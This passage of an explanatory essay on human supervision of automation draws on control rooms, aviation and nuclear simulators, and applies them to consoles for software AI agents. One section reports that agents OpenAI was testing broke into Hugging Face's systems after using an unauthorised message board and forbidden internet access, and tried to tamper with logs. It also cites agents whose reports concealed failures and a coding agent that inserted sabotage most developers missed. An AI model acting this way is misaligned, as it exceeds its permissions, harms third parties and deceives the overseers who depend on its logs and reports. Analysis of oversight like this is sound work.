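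Many of the proposed remedies would be familiar in a control room, such as shifts, enforced breaks and regular practice without the automation. Another proposal is to separate the overseer from whoever benefits from her approval. An air traffic controller, for example, gains nothing if a particular flight arrives early. On most consoles for software agents, however, these are the same person, because the user who should reject bad code also wants the work finished.

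The most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the user catches, as airport security does by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring people's oversight is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

### How long OpenAI took to learn what its agents had done

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give dates for what its staff saw:

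| Date | What staff saw | What they did or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp that the agents were communicating |
| 27 June | A security alert | They traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert, after an internal service failed | They took the service offline and made repairs, and tests resumed on 7 July |
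| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A further alert | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen login details that matched Hugging Face's findings | They connected their agents with the break-in |

OpenAI therefore learned what its agents had done nine days after the break-in began, and four days after the victim had announced it. Counting from the alert on 27 June, the staff had 14 days before the break-in and took 23 to make the connection, a time margin of minus nine days. This measure is a little unfair, because nobody in June could have recognised a break-in that had not yet happened, but the staff already had evidence that agents were getting round their restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report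 shows that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

The alarms worked, and in June the investigators traced the activity to the right test, but as in FirstEnergy's control room, different people had different parts of the evidence. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, and the alerts came from security tools, not from someone following each agent on a console. An ordinary user's coding agent is a much smaller problem, but a company that runs hundreds of agents needs someone to connect the separate alerts.

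### Undo, logs and software monitors

Agent consoles have some advantages that control rooms lack. Many software actions can be undone, unlike a missile launch. If an agent works on a separate copy of the code, its user can discard the copy, and nothing reaches customers until someone accepts the changes. The user then has no deadline and can take a day to review them.

Restoring a system doesn't help with an email the agent has sent, a payment it has made or private data it has published. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that such outside consequences can remain after the system is restored. A user also has to notice a fault before she can undo it, and by then other work may depend on it.

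Consoles could reserve approval requests for actions that are hard to reverse. If only one of the 12 actions in a typical task is hard to reverse, a user with 20 tasks a day answers 20 requests instead of 240. At a minute each, that takes 20 minutes instead of four hours, and she is more likely to read each one.

A second advantage is that software can log every command and file change, whereas a plant has instruments only where somebody installed them. Investigators can often use such a log to reconstruct what happened, but a supervisor can't read it as fast as it arrives. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second from coding agents, against about 5.3 for an adult reader, so an hour of one agent's output takes between six and nine hours to read. After the Hugging Face incident, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to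 understand the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Operators also need to know whether the agent wrote the log, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. If the agent wrote "tests passed", the line is like the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed that the signal to close had been sent but not whether the valve had closed. If separate software ran the tests and recorded the result, the line is more like a reading from a position sensor on the valve. The log also needs protection, since Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs.

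Other software can do some of the monitoring. Anthropic's auto mode handles some approvals, and OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. However, OpenAI ran this test itself on events it already understood, and a flag still needs a response, which was missing on 27 June. In an experiment with more than 100 developers, cited by Long and colleagues, 94 per cent failed to notice sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

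A monitor that can hold an action for review should therefore do better than one that only warns, because it can act without waiting for the operator, as a relay does when it trips a line. It suits rules that software can check exactly, such as a ban on contacting outside servers. Judging whether a change is wise is harder, particularly for a monitor built on the same kind of model as the agent, because it may miss the same problems. A monitor that holds up too much good work will also annoy users, and those who can turn off approval requests will probably turn off the monitor as well.

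## Experiments on operators' mental models and predictable automation

Investigators write reports about operators who took over too late or because of a false belief, but seldom about those who took over in time, so accidents alone can't show how much the automation contributed. Experimenters can give similar people different amounts of automation, make it fail and compare how they cope. They can also pause a simulator and check whether operators know what the machine is about to do. Both kinds of test are relevant to Shneiderman's claim about clear mental models, though most participants so far have been students.

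### Does more automation make people worse at taking over?

In 1995 Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition of situation awareness became the standard one, and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which students chose routes in a car-navigation task. They were helped by an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control, from choosing without help to watching the system choose. When the system broke down and the students had to choose alone, those who had relied on it most took longer. They had picked up the basic facts as well as the other students had, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the students watching the system instead of working out the routes themselves.

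The psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined that experiment with 17 others in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes over a later stage. They then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking on each measure of performance. Take every pair of conditions in an experiment, and let $C$ be the number of pairs in which more automation went with a higher score and $D$ the number in which it went with a lower one. If there are no ties,

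$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If takeovers were worse with more automation in two pairs and better in one, $\tau$ is −1/3. These were the averages:

| Measure | Experiments | Average $\tau$ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
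| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest.

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the harm is less certain. Onnasch and her colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they expected. Their results for takeover (p = 0.03) and awareness (p = 0.049) would miss the usual threshold of 0.05 in ordinary two-sided tests. Individual experiments also disagree. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber with 30 participants, awareness tended to rise with the degree of automation and takeovers hardly changed.

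The most quoted finding is that people seemed to cope much worse with a breakdown if the automation had been choosing actions than if it had only been collecting and analysing information. A likely reason is that people remember choices better when they made them themselves. Tools such as SMART and GridOptions would be on the risky side, since they propose actions even though people decide. In the six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions, the average correlation with takeover performance was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured takeovers, and both came from Onnasch's own research group in Berlin. Designers should treat the boundary as a good hypothesis.

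### The nuclear operators who did not fit

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that these results provide little evidence about control rooms. Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested only students. The other four tested military personnel (in two of them), air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Of these four, only the study of air traffic controllers measured takeovers after a breakdown, and it found no relation between takeovers and the degree of automation.

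In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, reanalysed four older studies on nuclear plant simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while the operators supported it and dealt with failures. The researchers searched the performance scores, videos and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track. They found 17 probable cases, but after process experts had examined them, the expected decline in performance was absent.

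Another of the four studies shows how hard it can be to measure the degree of automation. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long each automatic device had been active. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula. A plant is harder to rank than a laboratory task with one automatic function because it has hundreds of controllers, interlocks and protective devices.

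The main evidence comes from a 2002 experiment. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) used it to test the lumberjack effect directly. Licensed crews carried out procedures on a full-scale simulator, by hand or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. In some runs a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close, as at Three Mile Island. The crews' situation awareness increased with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on how well the crews handled the failure did not appear.

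Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system went on working. The lumberjack effect is about people whose automation fails or gives wrong advice.
- The awareness test asked operators which readings were important, which is different from knowing what those readings were.
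- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- There were only eight crews, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance during the failure.

The objection about awareness is the most damaging. Frederick, at Three Mile Island, knew that the water level in the pressuriser was important, so he would have done well on this test even though he was wrong about how much water was in the reactor. The operators' ratings also matter, because they came from professionals describing their own work and the trend was statistically reliable (p < 0.01).

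The objection about the valve is a fair defence of the lumberjack effect, but it is weaker for control rooms, where the plant often fails while the automation does what its designers intended. The injection pumps at Unit 2 worked, and so did the relays in Ohio. Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued that researchers concentrate too much on simple breakdowns of the automation and neglect automation that acts correctly on a false reading or that its operators misunderstand. The accidents in air traffic control, nuclear power and air defence support their argument.

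Students and professionals might differ for other reasons. In most laboratory experiments the automation fails at random, so participants cannot learn when to distrust it, whereas a controller knows that her conflict probe is less reliable in strong winds. That would make laboratory results too pessimistic. But laboratory participants often meet several failures in an hour, and people get better at spotting failures after the first. An operator who meets one in ten years has no such warning, so the results may instead be too optimistic. Operators also have colleagues to catch their mistakes, while most students in these experiments work alone.

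Neither side has enough evidence on professionals to settle the argument. The laboratory trade-off is a good reason to test how well any new system's own crews take over when the automation itself fails, but not to assume that a particular plant should stop at a medium degree of automation, a rule that even Onnasch and her colleagues doubted.

### How to test awareness

Freezing the simulator without warning and blanking the screens while people answer questions is a better test than rating the importance of readings. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, did this with 31 people looking after four simulated aircraft tasks. They stopped each 24-minute run 12 times at unpredictable moments and asked 18 yes-or-no questions each time. Questions about the fuel task might test noticing (whether a pump was on), understanding (whether the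 level in a tank was rising) and foresight (whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds).

The participants also wore sensors that recorded their brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. From these recordings, Smith and colleagues could predict about 36 per cent of the variation in total awareness scores, 26 per cent in foresight and none in understanding. Understanding was the component that suffered in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and that the crew at Three Mile Island lacked. Such sensors may therefore be able to warn that an operator is losing track, but so far they can't show whether she has misunderstood the plant.

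### Automation bias

Operators can also make mistakes when the automation appears to be working, because they accept its output. Psychologists measure this automation bias by counting omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice although other evidence contradicts it.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the effects of missed and wrong prompts from an automatic aid, with 80 students doing a simple simulated flying task. Some students had the aid, which prompted them when something needed attention, and the rest had only the gauges, which were always right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it prompted an action that the gauges showed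 to be wrong, about 65 per cent of the students' responses followed the aid.

Automation can also mislead professional pilots, though perhaps less easily than students with an hour's practice. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that showed where ice was forming, and others had one that showed them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than pilots with none. Sarter and Schroeder preferred, unless the automation was extremely reliable, the display that only described the ice. This preference fits the boundary between analysis and action.

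These experiments show that a tool can lower performance below the level people reach without it, but not that people should check every recommendation. If each check takes a minute and the software is wrong once in 10,000 times, an operator will spend an average of nearly 167 hours to catch one mistake. That much checking may be worthwhile for a missile launch but not for a flight delay.

### Do operators know what the automation will do next?

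The best evidence on operators' mental models comes from pilots, because their automation has been sophisticated for decades and they train for it thoroughly. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how well pilots understood the flight management system, linked computers that can automatically fly a planned route, climb, descend and control the engines.

Sarter and Woods surveyed 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots for a 1992 paper and 167 Airbus A320 pilots for a 1997 paper. Many described what the researchers came to call automation surprises, in which the aircraft did something the pilots had not expected and could not explain. For a 1994 simulator study, Sarter and Woods gave 20 experienced airline pilots a flight with tasks designed to test their knowledge of the automation. The pilots handled routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties arose in unusual situations under time pressure,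 because they did not know which mode the system was in or had gaps in their mental models. Some had not realised that these gaps existed.

Shneiderman's claim predicts better results from people with this much training and responsibility. The studies are old, and airlines have since improved both training and displays, so the numbers are not a reliable guide to pilots today. But the studies show that long experience of routine operation does not by itself produce a complete mental model, because a pilot can use the same few functions for years without learning what the others do.

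Part of the difficulty is the number of mode combinations. A pilot can engage the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the guidance display separately, and each has several modes. With five vertical modes, four steering modes and three thrust modes, there are 60 possible combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US government working group that reported that several airlines had told pilots to use fixed "levels of automation". The airlines dropped the idea after finding that the combinations did not form a single scale.

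### Mode confusion: a worked example

Mode confusion means the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. It is dangerous because the same command then has an effect she does not expect.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended far too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators could not prove the cause. SA Technologies, the company Endsley founded, lists the accident as a possible mode error, in which the crew set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to set 3.3 degrees.

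Pilots could enter either kind of descent with the same knob. In one mode, the aircraft followed a chosen angle, and "−3.3" on the panel meant 3.3 degrees down. In the other, it followed a chosen vertical speed, and "−33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed $s$, a descent at angle $\gamma$ has a vertical speed of

$$v = s \tan \gamma$$

At 145 knots, $s$ is about 14,700 feet a minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058. The aircraft should therefore have lost about 850 feet a minute:

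| | Angle mode | Vertical-speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Number the pilot dials | 33 | 33 |
| What the panel shows | −3.3 | −33 |
| What the aircraft does at 145 knots | Loses 850 feet a minute | Loses 3,300 feet a minute |
| Descent angle | 3.3 degrees | 12.7 degrees |
| Time to lose 2,400 feet | 2 min 50 s | 44 s |

A pilot could have known how both modes worked and still made this mistake. His mental model would have been correct, but he would have lacked situation awareness because he did not know which mode was active. To catch the error, he would have had to notice a missing decimal point, or the instrument that showed the rate of descent, during a busy approach in cloud at night. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speeds with four digits, so that −3300 no longer looks like −3.3.

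Some mode changes are harder to follow because the system makes them itself, for example when the aircraft reaches the height the pilot selected. A display can show the change, but the pilot has to look at it. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, that was also mode confusion, because the director knew what "ready" meant in the mode he thought the batteries were in, but they were in a different one.

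### Does showing the machine's reasoning help?

Designers can reduce surprises by making automation more transparent. A widely used model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, divides transparency into three levels. At the first level, a grid assistant might show the operator its plan to reconnect one line to relieve another. At the second, it would add the reason for the plan, which is that the other line is at 104 per cent of its limit. At the third, it would also forecast that the load on that line will fall to 88 per cent within a minute, and show how uncertain the forecast is.

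Effects on situation awareness, workload and performance should be assessed separately, because a display could improve one and harm another. In a 2024 review of 17 experiments, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found promising evidence that greater transparency generally improves situation awareness and performance without a clear increase in workload. The workload finding is the most useful of the three, because designers had feared that extra information would overload operators.

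These experiments often measure performance by whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, which is easier to test than whether they can take over a plant. In a typical task, a student chooses which uncrewed vehicle to send somewhere, and the automation's recommendation is sometimes wrong because it has no information about a change in the weather or the commander's wishes. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more transparency made people more accurate in using such automation, but that letting them choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. A fixed setting also suits control rooms, where two operators looking at the same display should see the same thing.

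Experiments with professionals are rarer. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 nautical navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. This tests whether mariners can understand the system's plans, but not whether they could take the helm in time when a plan is wrong.

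The nuclear results depend on what the display explains. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy when automation works unseen on individual components, such as valves and controllers. They advise caution about extending this conclusion to automation that acts more like an agent, with a broader task and some discretion over how to do it. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review of 52 articles, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) report that the helpful displays showed which automatic components were running, how they worked and how they affected one another.

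A plausible reason for the difference is that a display showing a controller holding a valve at 80 per cent gives the operator a fact she can combine with others, while an agent's explanation covers a whole plan that she has to read, judge and connect with the state of the plant. She may also treat a fluent explanation as a reason to stop checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy with software agents.

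Explanations also take time to read. A Patriot operator with 5 seconds to spare who spent 8 reading an explanation would finish 3 seconds too late. According to slides on a NASA website, transparency can reduce the greater problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. This is reasonable where operators have minutes, but operators with only seconds need the explanation beforehand, during planning or training.

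### Do operators prefer machines that act as they would?

A controller may fully understand the software's solution and still reject it because she would have solved the problem differently. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested how much it matters whether the software solves a problem the way the controller would, a match they called strategic conformance.

Their best-known experiment had two parts. First, 16 air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft on a simulator, and the researchers recorded their solutions. Some weeks later the controllers returned to try what they believed was a new automatic advisory tool. The researchers had rotated the earlier traffic patterns and changed the call signs so that the controllers would not recognise the traffic. The tool was fake, and its suggestions were either the controller's own earlier solution or a different one that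 a colleague had used.

The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. This suggests that personalised advice could speed up the introduction of useful tools that controllers might otherwise reject. Yet the controllers rejected their own solutions about a quarter of the time. No software could match a controller's approach more closely than an exact replay, so controllers might reject a personalised tool's advice about as often.

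The controllers may have distrusted any advice from a machine, or they may not solve the same problem the same way every time. Westin and his colleagues later investigated both possibilities. The second would make personalisation difficult. If a controller repeats her own solution only three times in four, a model that matches all her solutions one day will mispredict a quarter of them when she faces the same conflicts the next. She may also be right to reject the advice, because her second solution may be better than her first.

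The MAHALO project, which the European Union funded from 2020 to 2022, applied the same idea using machine learning. The researchers trained some models to imitate an individual controller and others to imitate a group. They also used reinforcement learning to find efficient solutions that might not resemble either. They varied how much explanation the display showed, and tested the advice in simulations with more than 30 controllers from Italy and Sweden. Personalised advice did not consistently do better than the alternatives, and neither did the fullest explanations. Controllers' reactions depended on the conflict and on how far the proposed solution differed from their own.

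This is less tidy than the replay experiment but closer to what a real tool could offer, since a learned model only approximates its controller. Developers should probably not spend heavily on personalising advice until they know that their own users respond to it. Personalisation also complicates handovers in a control centre, because a colleague who takes over a sector has to learn how the previous controller's software behaves or switch it to her own settings, and aircraft that were following one plan may be given another.

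### Three meanings of predictability

Engineers, operators and researchers often mean different things when they call a machine predictable:

- A consistent machine gives the same response to the same input in the same internal state.
- A foreseeable machine is one whose response a trained operator can correctly predict from the situation and the displays.
- A conforming machine does what the operator would have done herself.

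A machine can have any one of these qualities without the others, as some of the earlier cases show:

| Machine | Consistent? | Foreseeable? | Conforming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot launcher that fired once it was ready, on Hawley's account | Yes | Not to the director, who had the wrong mode in mind | No |
| Waymo car that waited for an answer at a dark traffic light | Yes | Yes, for a single car | No, a driver would have taken her turn |
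| Advisory tool that replayed a controller's own solution | Yes | Untested | Yes, though she might still reject it |
| Cooling controller that keeps learning | Only between updates | Within its limits | Often not |

Consistency matters most to engineers who test the machine, because a test means little if the machine may act differently next time. Conformance matters for acceptance. To supervise a machine, an operator mainly needs to predict what it will do. She can manage software that always turns the second aircraft to the right, even if she would have changed its altitude, as long as she knows it will turn.

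Shneiderman's claim about clear mental models is about machines whose actions operators can predict. To test whether operators have such a model, a developer can pause a simulator and ask them what the automation will do next. If they correctly predict 17 out of 20 actions, the developer has a baseline score to improve on. Proving only that a controller is consistent, or that operators like its choices, does not show that they have such a model.

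### What predictability costs

The first argument against predictable machines is that predictability reduces performance. Google accepted smaller energy savings in exchange for a narrower operating range, and the simple rule that Spain's renewable plants followed made the voltage problem worse. In air defence, another disadvantage is that the enemy may be able to predict the machine's behaviour too.

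The second argument is that operators become less watchful when a machine always behaves as expected. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested a version of this in 1993 with 24 students, who flew a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and checked an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some students and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. The first group caught about a third of the system's failures, and the second caught about 82 per cent. Constant reliability was a problem even when the system was right only a little more than half the time.

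Psychologists call the resulting poor monitoring complacency. The word is slightly unfair, since the students had two other tasks and it made sense to check less often on something that usually worked without their help. But the difference was large. We should expect complacency in control rooms like Shneiderman's, where the screens are steady and the machines are predictable.

The best reply is that knowing how reliable a system is differs from knowing how it will behave. The students knew roughly how often the system failed, but could not predict which engine problem it would miss next. An operator who knows that a conflict probe does badly when an aircraft is climbing can watch climbing aircraft closely and relax about the rest. If the probe's failures were random, she would have to check everything or nothing. This reply is plausible but needs a direct test, in which two groups use equally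 reliable automation and only one can learn when it is likely to fail.

Manual practice and training can keep people alert without making the automation erratic. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1996 that people monitored automation better after doing its job by hand for ten minutes. In a 2008 experiment by Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Students who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those the researchers had only warned about such failures. Training reduced complacency, but some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

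Unpredictable automation can also lead operators to intervene when they don't need to. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory finding that when automation greatly exceeds human ability, people feel they contribute too little and may intervene more often than necessary. An operator who does not understand an effective action may well reverse it, in which case the automation's extra performance appears only in tests without an operator.

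Both arguments come down to a comparison that a company could make for its own plant. Let $c$ be the daily cost of restricting the machine to foreseeable behaviour, $f$ the number of times a day that an operator has to take over, and $H$ the cost of a failed takeover. If her chance of success is $q_p$ with the predictable machine and $q_u$ with the unpredictable one, the restriction is worthwhile when

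$$c < f H (q_p - q_u)$$

Suppose that the restriction costs £200 a day, operators have to take over once every 500 days, and a failed takeover costs £1 million. If predictability raises the chance of a successful takeover from 70 to 85 per cent, it saves an average of £300 a day, so the company should accept the restriction. If complacency reduces the improvement to 5 percentage points, the saving is only £100 a day, and the company would do better to let the machine use its full range. If a failed takeover cost £10 million, even the smaller improvement would justify the restriction.

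Engineers can often estimate the cost of the restriction and the harm, but the difference between the two success rates is harder to determine. Takeovers are rare in real plants, and experiments vary the amount of automation or the explanation far more often than they vary how predictable the machine is. This lack of evidence is more serious for learning systems, because each update can change the operator's chance of success. Amazu and colleagues, for example, compared levels of support at their simulated plant but did not change the AI halfway through.

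A company could use its own simulator to test whether updating a learned controller damages operators' mental models of it. Crews would work with the controller until they could predict most of its moves. The company would then install an update without changing the display and test the crews' predictions again. If a crew that predicted 17 moves out of 20 now predicts 11, the update has damaged their mental model, even if the controller performs better. The company could then retrain the crew before the update reaches the plant. It could also trigger a failure in the simulator to see whether predicting less accurately makes the crew slower to take over.
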